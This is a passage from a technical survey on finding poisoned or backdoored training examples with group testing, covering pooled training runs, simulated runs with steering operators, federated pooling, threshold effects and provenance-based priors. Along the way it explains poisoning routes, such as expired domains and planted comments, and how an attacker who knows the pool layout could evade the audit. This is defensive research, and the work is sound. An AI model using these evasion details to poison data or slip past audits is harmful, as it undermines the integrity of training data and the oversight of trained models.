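| 5 of 5,025 web sources of images | warm start | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| 11 of 1,000 groups of book reviewers | warm start | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

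Precision, the share of flagged items that were poisoned, was high throughout, so an auditor could delete what the method flags and lose little clean data. But in the photograph experiments the method missed between an eighth and almost half of the poison.

The number of runs is a bigger obstacle. Lin and colleagues used between 8 and 48 times k·log₂ n runs, which would be roughly 6,600 to 40,000 for the running dataset, compared with the counting bound of 616. Their models were small enough to train in seconds or minutes, but few auditors could afford thousands of fine-tuning runs on a large language model.

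Records of origin considerably reduced the number of runs needed. In a further experiment with book reviews, Lin and colleagues sorted about 307,000 reviewers into 308 groups by the date of their first review, and poisoned 15 reviewers in two of the groups. For each run, they drew random groups and then random reviewers within those groups. In the analysis, they first looked for groups containing poisoned reviewers and then searched only within those groups. With about 1,600 runs, they found 60% of the poisoned reviewers at nearly perfect precision, whereas the ordinary method found none with the same number of runs. Both stages of the analysis used the same runs, so the plan remained non-adaptive.

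### Simulating the training runs

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) kept the random subsets and the lasso in *STRIDE* but removed the thousands of training runs. They wanted to trace a language model's prediction back to the examples behind it. They worked mainly with models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, which they had trained from scratch. The largest experiment used about 11.4 million training examples and 1,000 subsets. Each example belonged to ten subsets, so each subset held about 114,000 examples, or 1% of the data.

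Nobody trains a model on these subsets. Instead, each subset gets a steering operator, a small add-on that reads the internal activity of the finished model and shifts its predictions. The finished model itself stays frozen. All the operators share a small network that compresses the model's activity to 32 numbers, and each has its own weights for turning those numbers into a shift. Dagli and colleagues train the operators together with three goals:

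- With a subset's operator switched on, the model should predict the examples in that subset better.
- Its predictions on examples outside the subset should barely change.
- The responses of the 1,000 operators to any given text should be close to sums of effects of single examples, as y = Mw requires.

To trace a prediction, they switch on each operator in turn and record how much it improves the model's prediction of the text in question. The resulting 1,000 numbers take the place of y. The lasso then selects a few training examples that could account for them. In the experiments with models trained from scratch, it typically selected about 55.

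To check the method, Dagli and colleagues compared its predictions with the effects of training on 256 other random subsets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, averaged between 0.16 and 0.18 over 500 test texts. This was low, but the best of any method they tried. The closest competitor, AirRep, reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models. AirRep did better on FLAN, a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, the same size as the running dataset. It reached 0.21 there, compared with 0.19 for the steering operators.

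The speed is more impressive. For the largest model, the whole procedure took 9.9 hours on one GPU, compared with an extrapolated 116 hours for AirRep, which was too slow to finish at that size.

The mathematical case for using so few subsets comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list from few measurements. Dagli and colleagues reproduce a proof that the lasso's noiseless counterpart finds any k influential examples exactly, provided that effects add and that the examples' subsets overlap little. If each example is in d subsets, any group of s examples, for s up to 2k, must together cover more than five sixths of the d·s subsets they would cover without overlap. The number of subsets needed then grows as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of examples. For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, that is about 617, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

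The published design doesn't meet that condition for k = 50. A group of 100 examples, each in ten subsets, has 1,000 memberships. These memberships, spread at random over 1,000 subsets, cover only about 634 different subsets, and the condition requires more than 833. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the lasso may still succeed, though the proof doesn't guarantee it.

A second weakness, which matters more for rare poison, is that many examples are never used to teach the operators what their subsets contain. According to the published settings, the operators train for 10,000 steps, and each step draws two examples from each of eight subsets for this purpose. That makes 160,000 draws, so at least 98.6% of the 11.4 million examples are never drawn, and an operator can hardly reflect a poisoned example that was never drawn. With the same settings on the running dataset, each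 example would be drawn 1.6 times on average, and about ten of the 50 poisoned examples would never be drawn.

Sparsity is also less certain in fine-tuning. On FLAN the lasso assigned a nonzero effect to about a third of the 100,000 examples.

### Tracing leaked test questions

Dagli and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles an audit. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 22, 45 or 68 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The fine-tuned models solved 82 to 90% of the leaked problems but only 10 to 12% of problems that had not leaked.

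For each leaked problem, the researchers checked whether its copy in the training data had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. This was true for 32.6% of the leaked problems using the steering operators alone, and for 62.1% using LoGRA, a method based on gradients (the adjustments that each example would make to the model). It was true for 74.2% using at least one of the two, so the operators found some copies that LoGRA missed. But the operators' lowest scores are exactly zero, so a copy among them counts as found even though the operators assigned it no influence.

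The conditions were also much easier than in a search for rare poison. Every leaked problem appeared 100 times, so the copies made up roughly 10 to 30% of the 22,600 training examples. The researchers knew which problems had leaked, and without that knowledge the scores would have been little help. On one of the models, the highest score that any training example got for a problem averaged 7.44 for leaked problems and 7.07 for the others. A text-matching model found 92% of the copies because they were identical to the questions. An auditor who has the exact text of a suspect example should search for that text first.

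### Overlapping groups of contributors

The work on training on pools that comes closest to standard group testing is in federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each organisation, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a central server, which averages the copies. Since a copy can reveal something about the data it was trained on, many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined result. The server then can't inspect each client's copy separately, even if there is reason to suspect that one of the clients is poisoning the model.

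*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) lets the server see the combined results of small overlapping groups. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. The test matrix comes from an error-correcting code chosen so that no combination of the eight results reveals an aggregate of fewer than four clients' models. *FedGT* pools clients to protect privacy rather than to save resources, and the privacy requirement also sets the minimum pool size.

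The malicious clients changed one label in their training data, for example marking every horse as a deer. The server tested each group's combined model on 100 trusted pictures to measure how many horses it recognised, and summarised the relevant weights in the model's last layer as one number. It then clustered the groups on these two numbers. It classified the groups in the cluster with the best average recognition as negative and all the others as positive.

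This procedure turns a number into a yes or no without a cut-off fixed in advance. It gave the wrong answer for 5% of groups on handwritten digits, 9% on ordinary photographs and 20% on medical images of skin. The error rate on skin images is high partly because the hospitals' data differed greatly, so an honest client with unusual images could look malicious. An audit that pools examples by source would face the same problem with an honest but unusual source.

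The decoder computes how likely each client is to be malicious, given all eight results and an assumed error rate of 5% per test. It also estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of negative groups. One version flags that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. It misjudged an average of about 2.5 of the 15, counting both missed attackers and wrongly flagged honest clients. Another version flags every client above a set level of suspicion. It misjudged three to six.

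The second version made more errors than the first but was sometimes the better defence. With five malicious clients and ordinary photographs, an undefended model mistook nearly 40% of horses for deer. The first version reduced this to 18% and the second to 5%. The second did better because it removed more of the attackers, though it also removed more honest clients.

Xhemrishi and colleagues trained real models on real overlapping groups, but in an easy setting. They used only 15 clients (30 in a further experiment), and a malicious client supplied about a quarter of its group's data, whereas one example in 2,000 is poisoned in the running dataset. The exact decoder also becomes impractical with many tests, because each additional test can double the computation.

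### Knowing what to measure

All three projects measured a behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Lin and colleagues gave their models pictures with the red square, Dagli and colleagues used the leaked problems, and Xhemrishi and colleagues measured how well their models recognised the mislabelled class. An auditor searching for an unknown backdoor doesn't know which behaviour to measure. If the auditor never uses the trigger, a model trained on poisoned data behaves like a clean one, so every pool tests negative, however many pools the auditor tests.

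In a small classification task, the auditor can avoid this problem. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring the recognition rate of every label, which is easy with ten labels and would reveal an attack on one of them. A language model has no comparable list of labels to monitor. The auditor could measure general properties, such as how often the model helps with dangerous requests. This would find poison that changes the model's ordinary behaviour but would miss a backdoor triggered by an unusual phrase.

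The method therefore suits investigation better than routine screening. After an incident, investigators know at least one input that produces the bad behaviour, and they can use it to test every pool. If the trained models were saved, investigators can reuse them for later incidents. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, three attackers with different triggers each poisoned 20 photographs in the same dataset. Given a picture containing one trigger, the method identified that attacker's photographs with 96 to 97% precision and 66 to 90% recall. An investigator who knew only one trigger would have learned nothing about the other two attacks.

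### When effects don't add

In the photograph experiment, the response to the red square rose from nothing to full strength as the random subsets grew from about 10% to 50% of the data. Since 50 photographs were poisoned, these subsets held on average 5 to 25 of them. An additional poisoned photograph had no effect below that range, or above it, where the attack already worked. A sum of fixed effects can describe the steep middle part of the curve, but not the flat parts on either side.

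The lasso may still be useful, since the average marginal effect is well defined even when effects don't add. But the auditor learns something only from pools in the steep part. When Lin and colleagues put every example into each subset with probability one half, recall in the handwriting experiment fell from 79% to 8% with the same number of runs. Varying the subset sizes protected them against not knowing where the steep part lies.

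The steering operators are trained partly to make their responses add. When Dagli and colleagues dropped that goal, the rank correlation for the largest model fell from 0.17 to 0.09. The simulation's additivity therefore comes partly from how the operators were trained, and it isn't evidence that the effects of real training add. If 30 poisoned examples work only together, an operator trained to produce sums may remove the interaction that the auditor needs to detect.

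### The threshold effect

Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded, which implies a threshold between those numbers. Clean data hardly weakened the attack, so dilution matters less here than when a pool is tested by reading it. But splitting the data into pools reduces the number of poisoned documents in each pool, possibly below the threshold.

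Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, and a model must train on at least 200 of them to acquire the backdoor. A model trained on the whole dataset has the backdoor. A random half of the dataset contains about 125 of the poisoned documents, give or take 8, and will practically never contain 200. Every pool of that size or smaller tests negative, so an auditor who trusted the OR rule would declare the whole dataset clean. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues similarly note in *Poison Forensics* (2022), a paper on tracing an attack back to the data that caused it, that part of the poison may not be enough to reproduce the attack.

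An auditor can guard against this mistake by first training a model on the whole dataset. If that model shows the behaviour but none of the models trained on pools do, the pools are too small. If the whole-dataset model doesn't show it, there is too little poison to cause that behaviour, although the poison may still become dangerous when someone adds more data from the same source.

Threshold group testing deals with such tests. In its simplest form, a pool is positive if it contains at least u defective items and negative otherwise. The OR rule is the special case u = 1. Each test still has two possible outcomes, so the counting bound for the running dataset is still 616 tests.

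The best pool size, however, is much larger. Suppose the attack on the running dataset needs 30 of the 50 poisoned examples. A pool of 1,400 examples, ideal under the OR rule, contains fewer than one poisoned example on average, so it is useless here. A random half of the dataset contains at least 30 only 10% of the time. To have roughly even odds of containing that many, each pool must include about 60% of the data, or 60,000 examples.

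A rough calculation shows how many such pools the auditor would need. Let each pool include a fraction f of the examples, chosen at random. Adding a particular poisoned example to a pool changes the result only if the pool already contains exactly u − 1 of the other k − 1 poisoned examples, which happens with probability

Δ = C(k − 1, u − 1) · f^(u−1) · (1 − f)^(k−u).

Under the OR rule, with f = 1.4%, Δ is 0.50. With u = 30 and f = 60%, it is only 0.12, so each pool says much less about the examples in it. But each example is also in far more pools, and the two changes nearly cancel. Suppose the auditor compares, for every example, the share of positive results among pools with it and pools without it. To separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones with few errors, the expected difference should be about six times its standard error, which requires about

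9 / (Δ² · f · (1 − f))

pools when half of them are positive. This comes to roughly 2,600 pools under the OR rule and 2,800 with a threshold of 30.

So a known threshold hardly increases the number of tests, at least with noiseless results and this simple decoder, but it makes each test much larger. The 2,800 training runs would process about 170 million examples, compared with fewer than 4 million for the 2,600 runs under the OR rule.

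The auditor won't know the threshold. With pools of 60%, practically every pool is positive if the attack needs only ten poisoned examples, and practically every pool is negative if it needs 45. Mixing pool sizes, as Lin and colleagues did, ensures that some pools are informative but wastes many others. They also tried their estimator on a simulated threshold, with 1,000 items and a score of 1 whenever at least two of three particular items were present. With few runs, it estimated the items' effects more accurately than the other methods they compared, though a threshold of two is mild compared with one of 30 or 200.

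The threshold may also be blurred, so a more general model has a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. Pools with at most ℓ defective items are always negative, pools with at least u are always positive, and pools in between can be either. A pool can distinguish two candidate sets of poisoned examples only if it contains at least u members of one and at most ℓ of the other, so one set must have at least u − ℓ members that the other lacks. With the limits of 100 and 250 from Souly and colleagues, that is 150 members. Two candidate sets of 500 poisoned documents could therefore each contain up to 149 documents that the other lacks and still be consistent with the same results in every possible pool.

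This is a worst case, in which results between the limits are as unhelpful as possible. In real training runs in that range, the poisoning probably succeeds more often as the number of poisoned examples increases, so repeated runs would give some information. Pools drawn from a single source can also help. If all 50 poisoned examples in the running dataset came from one source, a pool of that source's 500 examples would contain all 50 and pass a threshold of 30, which random pools of the same size would practically never reach.

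## Choosing the pools in advance

Whichever test the auditor uses, they have to decide which examples go into which pool. If they have no reason to suspect one example more than another, and the test follows the OR rule without error, they only have to choose how many examples to put in each pool and how many pools to put each example in.

### How large a pool should be

Put m of the n examples into a pool at random. Each of the k poisoned examples stays out with probability 1 − m/n, so the pool is negative with probability

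(1 − m/n)^k ≈ e^(−mk/n).

The quantity mk/n is the average number of poisoned examples per pool, which Aldridge and colleagues write as ν. A test is most informative when it comes out negative half the time. That gives ν = ln 2, or about 0.69, and a pool size of

m = n ln 2 / k,

which is 1,386 for the running dataset.

| Pool size | Average number of poisoned examples | Chance of a positive result | Information per test |
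|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0125 | 1.2% | 0.10 bits |
| 500 | 0.25 | 22% | 0.76 bits |
| 1,386 | 0.69 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 2,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.95 bits |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.41 bits |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 bits |

The information gained per test changes slowly around the best pool size. If a detector works poorly on pools of 1,386 examples, an auditor can use pools of 500 and still learn three quarters as much from each test.

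### Drawing the pools at random

The simplest random plan is the Bernoulli design, in which the auditor independently includes each example in each pool with probability ν/k. With ν = ln 2, this probability is 1.4% for the running dataset, so each pool has about 1,386 examples.

Assigning examples to pools by coin flip leaves some examples in very few pools. With 1,000 pools, an example joins 14 on average, but about 580 of the 100,000 examples end up in five or fewer, and about ten in two or fewer. If a clean example is in only two pools, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that both also contain poisoned examples, in which case no negative result clears it.

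The near-constant design avoids this by fixing the number of pools per example. Each example joins L = νT/k pools chosen at random, where T is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and ν = ln 2, L is 14. The number is only "near-constant" because the design lets an example draw the same pool twice, which simplifies the proofs. An auditor can just draw 14 different pools. An auditor can also fix the pool sizes by shuffling the dataset, cutting it into equal pools, and repeating this L times. Fixing the sizes makes little difference when pools are large, but it is the natural choice when they have to be small.

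### From rates to numbers of tests

Aldridge and colleagues compare plans by their rate, the number of bits learned per test, which is the counting bound divided by the number of tests. These rates are limits as the dataset size n grows to infinity and the number of defective items grows as n^α. For the running dataset, α is about 0.34.

The rate also depends on the decoder. Two simple decoders, COMP and DD, are the benchmarks here. COMP clears every example that appears in a negative pool and flags all the others. DD starts the same way but flags an example only if it is the only remaining suspect in some positive pool. The table gives the rates that Aldridge and colleagues report, at α = 0.34, and the number of tests that their formulas imply for the running dataset.

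| Decoder | Bernoulli rate | Tests | Near-constant rate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | just under 1 | 550 | 1 | 548 |
| DD | 0.53 | 1,033 | 0.69 | 791 |
| COMP | 0.35 | 1,565 | 0.46 | 1,198 |

For both simple decoders, fixing the number of pools per example raises the rate by about 31%.

These counts are estimates from asymptotic formulas, and the one in the first row is too low. No plan can reliably succeed with 548 tests, because the counting bound is 616. The estimate uses the formula k log₂(n/k), which omits a term proportional to k. That term hardly matters in an enormous dataset, but here it adds about 70 tests.

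The other rows are optimistic too. With Bernoulli pools and inclusion probability p, the chance that a given clean example never appears in a negative pool is

(1 − p(1 − p)^k)^T.

The best p for COMP is 1/(k + 1), which gives pools of nearly 2,000 examples rather than 1,386, because COMP uses only the negative pools. According to the formula, COMP wrongly flags one clean example on average at 1,565 tests. Reducing the chance of any false flag to 5% requires about 1,980 tests, or about 1,500 with the near-constant design.

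DD has a similar problem at 791 tests. About 50 clean examples would remain under suspicion, and by a rough calculation they would keep DD from identifying around ten of the poisoned ones. At 1,000 tests, only about seven clean examples remain under suspicion, and the chance of any mistake falls to about 3%. So 1,000 tests is a reasonable working figure for a fixed plan with a perfect test and large pools.

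In theory, a better decoder could close the gap between 1,000 and 616. According to Aldridge and colleagues, Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and others proved that no fixed plan has a higher limiting rate than the near-constant design, but at this α the proof uses a decoder that must search too many candidate sets to be practical. The same researchers found a plan with an efficient decoder. It arranges examples and pools in a ring of compartments, decodes the first few compartments with extra tests, and uses those answers to help decode the next. As far as Aldridge and colleagues know, nobody has tried it. The published plan uses √(ln n) compartments, which is about three for the running dataset, so few, if any, compartments would be left to benefit from the first answers.

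For random pools that are positive half the time, Aldridge and colleagues describe an "all-or-nothing" threshold at k log₂(n/k) tests. With slightly more tests than this, some decoder can recover nearly all the defective items, but with slightly fewer, any list of k suspects will contain almost none of them. An auditor with half the necessary tests therefore generally can't expect to find half of the poisoned examples this way. A longer list can still be useful. With 300 tests and four pools per example, COMP would clear about 94% of the dataset and leave some 5,650 suspects, including all 50 poisoned examples. An auditor who needs a short list does better to audit only part of the dataset, using enough tests for a part of that size.

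### Not knowing how many are poisoned

The best pool size depends on k, which the auditor can only guess. Aldridge and colleagues work out what a wrong guess costs for COMP with Bernoulli pools. If the true number of defective items is c times the guess, the auditor needs

e^(c−1) / c

times as many tests as with a plan made for the true number. A plan made for 50 poisoned examples when there are 200 needs five times as many tests, because 98% of its pools come back positive. A plan made for 200 when there are 50 needs only 1.9 times as many. It is therefore safer to guess high.

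An auditor who has no estimate of how many items are defective faces a harder problem. Bshouty (2026), in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, studied plans that must find any ℓ defective items, whatever the total. Such a plan would suit an auditor who needs only a few confirmed cases to justify a full investigation. If the total, k, is known to within a constant factor, about ℓ log(n/k) tests are enough. If it is unknown, the plan needs on the order of ℓ log²(n/ℓ) tests, and Bshouty proves that no fixed plan can do better.

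The proof follows from the table of pool sizes. The auditor has to allow for a range of possible totals of defective items, each double the last. Succeeding at any one total takes about ℓ log(n/k) bits of information. But a given pool is informative only for the few totals that put roughly one defective item in it. For much smaller totals it is almost surely negative, and for much larger ones almost surely positive. Added up over all the doublings, one pool supplies at most a constant number of bits, so the auditor needs enough pools to cover each doubling separately. The matching plan runs one set of pools for every doubling, plus a few pools of varying size that the auditor uses afterwards to decide which set to trust.

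In practice the auditor usually knows something. There are about 17 doublings between 1 and 100,000, but only four between 25 and 400.

### Plans that work for every placement

A random plan has a small chance of failing, and some placements of the poison make it fail. A disjunct test matrix prevents these failures. A matrix is d-disjunct if, for any d items and any other item, at least one pool contains the other item and none of the d. If at most d items are defective, every clean item is therefore in at least one negative pool, which shows that it is clean.

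The small matrix of seven items and three pools isn't even 1-disjunct. Item 1 is only in pool A, and item 3 is in pools A and B. If item 3 is defective, pool A tests positive, so no negative result can clear item 1.

Kautz and Singleton's classic construction, which Aldridge and colleagues describe in general form, produces a 50-disjunct matrix for the running dataset as follows:

1. Give each example its own quadratic, a + bx + cx², with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 100. Do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. There are 101³ such quadratics, or about a million, which is more than enough.
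2. For each x from 0 to 100, compute the value of the quadratic and put the example in the pool labelled with x and that value. Each example is then in 101 pools.
3. Because 101 is prime, two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x. A poisoned example therefore shares at most two pools with any given clean example.
4. Fifty poisoned examples can spoil at most 100 of a clean example's 101 pools, so at least one is negative.

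There are 101 × 101 = 10,201 pools, each with about 1,000 examples if the auditor spreads the quadratics evenly. That is a tenth of the tests needed to check every example separately, but ten times the 1,000 tests of the random plan. (Structure helps a good deal here. The standard proof that a suitable Bernoulli matrix exists needs about 61,000 pools.)

A better matrix might reduce the number of pools, but only to a limit. Chan, Jaggi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-adaptive Group Testing*, report that a guarantee requires on the order of d² log n / log d tests, while on the order of d log n is enough if the auditor accepts a small chance of error. The survey by Aldridge and colleagues includes a lower bound for the guarantee of 0.864(d + 1)² tests, or about 2,250 for d = 50.

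### An attacker who knows the matrix

A guarantee is mainly useful against an attacker who sees the pools first. Suppose a company assigns examples to pools by a published rule that depends on their position in the file, with 1,000 pools and 14 per example. The attacker can poison 50 positions that share as few pools as possible. By a rough calculation, close to 700 pools would then test positive, instead of about 500 under random placement. About 500 clean examples would appear only in positive pools, instead of about seven, and DD would identify practically none of the poisoned examples. The auditor would still have a list of about 550 suspects that includes all 50 poisoned examples, which limits the damage, but a fixed plan meant to identify them without further tests would have failed.

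Drawing the matrix at random after the data are frozen removes this advantage, and shuffling the columns of a ready-made matrix at that point works just as well. However, it has to be verifiable that the data were frozen first. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, and the auditor could take the random seed from a later public lottery draw.

Drawing the pools at random doesn't stop an attacker from choosing how many examples to poison. An attacker who expects a plan made for 50 poisoned examples can plant 500 and turn nearly every pool positive. A disjunct matrix has the same weakness, because its guarantee no longer holds when more than d items are defective. The guarantee also assumes a test that never errs, and no detector for training data comes close to that. A disjunct matrix seems worth using only where the pools have to be public before the data arrive,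 or where the auditor must reuse them on successive batches.

### When the pools have to be small

Dilution and false alarms may rule out pools of 1,000 or more. Suppose the detector can handle only 25 examples at a time. The auditor shuffles the dataset and cuts it into 4,000 pools of 25, then repeats the process until each example is in as many pools as planned. Each of a clean example's pools has about a 1.2% chance of containing poison, and the example stays under suspicion only if all of its pools contain poison.

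| Pools per example | Tests | Clean examples still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | about 1,190 |
| 2 | 8,000 | about 14 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 0.2 on average |

With a perfect test, the third set of pools is hardly worth running, because it takes 4,000 tests to clear 14 clean examples that the developer could simply delete. It is more useful when the test makes errors. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pools, two pools per example leave about 380 clean examples under suspicion, and three leave about 23.

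The way the pools overlap also matters. One layout places the examples in 160 grids of 25 by 25 and tests every row and every column, which again takes 8,000 tests. But if a grid holds two poisoned examples in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns test positive, and they cross at four places. The poisoned examples could be at either pair of opposite corners, and both possibilities give the same test results. With 50 poisoned examples, the auditor should expect about seven such pairs, which leave about 14 clean examples under suspicion. Shuffling the whole dataset before forming the second set of pools prevents most of these ambiguities, so a good decoder can clear most of those clean examples as well.

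Published theory gives similar numbers. Formulas from Gandikota and colleagues, summarized by Aldridge and colleagues, imply that a fixed plan with pools of 25 needs at least about 6,900 tests and that COMP succeeds with about 10,500. Gebhard and colleagues found the exact threshold for pools whose size stays constant as the dataset grows. When α is below one half, it is 2n/(m + 1), or 7,692 tests here. This corresponds to pools in which one example appears nowhere else and each of the other 24 appears in one other pool. If a pool held two examples that appeared nowhere else, the tests could not distinguish them.

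If the auditor must limit the total amount of text read, each example can join only a few pools, whatever their size. For at most g pools per example, the formula from Gebhard and colleagues gives g·k·(n/k)^(1/g) tests. That is about 4,470 tests for two pools per example, 1,890 for three and 1,340 for four, with pool sizes of roughly 45, 160 and 300. These are again asymptotic estimates, and with each of these designs about 50 clean examples would still appear only in pools that contain poison. Even so, most of the saving in tests comes from the first three or four readings of each example.

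### What a second round saves

With pools of 25, Dorfman's two rounds need about 5,240 tests. The first round tests 4,000 pools, and the second retests all 25 examples in each of the about 50 positive pools. This is well below the 8,000 or 12,000 tests of the fixed plan, and it leaves no clean example under suspicion. Repeatedly halving each positive pool takes more rounds but brings the total down to about 4,250.

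A second round helps a great deal when the detector can handle only small pools, but its advantage shrinks as the pools grow. With pools of 100 and three pools per example, a fixed plan takes 3,000 tests and leaves about 11 clean suspects. Dorfman's scheme takes about 4,450 tests even at its best pool size. A better two-round plan puts each example in several large pools first and then tests the remaining suspects singly. By the formula that Aldridge and colleagues give for such plans, putting each example in ten pools of about 1,400 would take about 870 tests on average, compared with about 1,000 for a fixed plan with large pools.

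Asymptotic theory supports the second half of that claim. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that two rounds can achieve k log₂(n/k) tests for every α between 0 and 1. Fixed plans match this only when α is small enough, as it is for the running dataset. In Scarlett's plan, the first round produces a list of k suspects with a few mistakes. The second round tests each suspect individually and, at the same time, searches the rest of the dataset for defective items the first round missed.

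Scarlett also allows for tests that give the wrong answer at random. If 11% of results are wrong, each test yields only about half a bit of information, and the two-round formula gives roughly 1,500 tests for the running dataset, or 2,000 with a practical decoder. About 420 of these are retests of the 50 suspects, eight or nine per suspect, which help only if the errors are independent.

### When defective items are common

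Everything so far relies on poison being rare. If the fraction of defective items stays constant as the dataset grows, no plan chosen in advance can reliably identify every item correctly with fewer tests than testing each one individually. Aldridge proved that with fewer tests than items, the chance of error stays above some positive constant. Bay, Price and Scarlett later showed that if the plan saves any fixed share of the tests, the chance of error approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

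An item is masked if every pool it belongs to also contains a different item that is defective. Its pools then test positive whether or not it is defective, so the auditor can't tell from the results whether it is. In a very large dataset with a fixed share of defective items, any plan with fewer tests than items leaves some items masked, and the auditor has to guess whether those items are defective.

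The theorem covers the running example, since 0.05% is a fixed fraction, but it describes the limit of large n, and real datasets with poison this rare are far too small for it to matter. Avoiding masked items takes about k ln k / (ln 2)² tests. At 0.05%, this exceeds n only for datasets with more than 10^400 examples. At 5%, it exceeds n above about 300,000 examples, and at 10%, above little more than 1,000.

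The result therefore matters for an auditor who has already narrowed the search. Suppose the auditor has reason to think that a tenth of one supplier's 500 examples are poisoned. A fixed pooled plan to classify all of them correctly would save few tests, if any. Reading all 500 is simpler and takes one person about two weeks, at ten minutes per example. If a second round is possible, Dorfman's scheme still cuts the number of tests by about 40% at that prevalence. An auditor who can accept some mistakes can also do better with a fixed plan, because the theorem applies only when every item has to be classified correctly.

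## Turning provenance records into prior probabilities

The designs so far treat every example alike because the auditor has no reason to suspect one more than another. But if provenance records show that earlier trouble came mostly from a few sources, the auditor can run more tests on those sources and fewer on the rest. In a fixed plan, the auditor does this by turning the records into a prior probability for each example before designing the pools.

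### Which records exist

In the running dataset, the auditor knows which of the 200 sources supplied each example. Real datasets may include more or less provenance information than this.

| Record | Use in an audit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain and crawl date | Shows who controlled a page when the crawler copied it | Domains change hands |
| Contributor | Links examples from the same person | One person can open many accounts |
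| Vendor | Links examples from the same paid supplier | Vendors may use subcontractors |
| Licence | Hints at the original publisher | Publishers usually report it themselves |
| Generating model | Links synthetic examples with a common origin | Easy to leave out |
| Edit history | Shows who changed an example, and when | Easy to lose when someone copies the data |

Recent audits have found the quality of such records to be poor, though they assessed whole datasets and models rather than single examples, and mostly looked at licences. Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models and datasets, has metadata fields for a model's licence, base model and training datasets (*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, 2026). Publishers fill these in themselves. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of the models on the hub declare their training data. Even a declared dataset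 can be hard to trace, because its name often omits the organisation that published it, a problem that *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) also reports. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) could match only 10,193 of 12,514 declared names to a dataset.

Jewitt and colleagues also examined 1,015 datasets labelled as free to reuse. Of these, 96.5% lacked the licence text that the label refers to, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of software applications on GitHub. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 28% kept the dataset's copyright notice. A licence is weak evidence about whether data is poisoned, but these figures show how easily information about origin is lost when data passes from one party to the next.

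There are many proposals for better records. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) recommends a provenance graph, a network of datasets, software and models that an investigator can follow from the raw data to the finished system or back. *Atlas* (2025) is a framework for provenance across the whole life of a model. Standards such as Datasheets for Datasets and CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning specify what to record. Jewitt and colleagues point out that such frameworks assume the information exists and is reliable.

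### Why origin predicts risk

The classic demonstration concerns datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues noticed that many of the domains on these lists had expired. Anyone could buy such a domain and serve new pictures from the old addresses to people who downloaded the dataset later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 in 2022. All of those pictures would have come from domains that had recently changed hands, so an auditor with registration dates could have put the domains in a high-risk group without looking at any pictures.

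Carlini and colleagues also proposed publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every item so that users can detect later changes. This defence closes the route wherever a dataset's maintainers adopt it, but attackers have since gained other options. Graf and colleagues studied poison planted in comment sections, where the domain can be reputable and its owner unchanged. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough, so an attacker doesn't need anywhere near 40,000. A domain's reputation is therefore a weaker guide than it was. It is probably more useful now to record whether outsiders could write to a source and whether anyone checked what they wrote.

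### From a record to a probability

The obvious starting point is the share of poisoned examples that earlier audits found in each source. This raw rate is unreliable for sources with few checks. One bad example in 20 gives 5%, and none in 20 gives zero, though neither figure is believable. The usual remedy is to pull each rate towards the average for all sources. If earlier auditors checked N examples from a source and found x poisoned, the smoothed estimate is

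q = (x + s·m) / (N + s),

where m is the average rate and s sets the strength of the pull. It is as if the auditor had already checked s more examples from the source and found poison at the average rate. With m = 0.05% and s = 200, the estimates look like this:

| Past checks | Poisoned | Raw rate | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.033% |
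| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.84% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.0045% |

The choice of s depends on how much the sources differ. In the standard model behind the formula, s = 200 means that the sources' true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.16%, three times the average rate. That suits a dataset in which most sources are clean and a few are bad.

The past checks need to be random, because if earlier auditors read only the examples that looked odd, their poisoning rates are too high. The rates also leave out any poison the auditors failed to recognise. The formula gives a source with no history the average rate, which may be too low, since an attacker can often create a new source at will.

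The auditor next compares the priors with a random sample from the dataset. Suppose that, based on the records, the auditor gives each of 5,000 examples from ten risky sources a 0.9% probability of being poisoned, and each of the other 95,000 a probability of 0.0053%. The auditor then expects 45 poisoned examples in the risky group and five in the trusted group. Reading 500 random examples from the risky group takes about 83 hours and should turn up four or five poisoned ones. If the prior is correct, a sample of this size will contain no poisoned examples only 1% of the time. If the auditor finds none, the prior is therefore probably too high.

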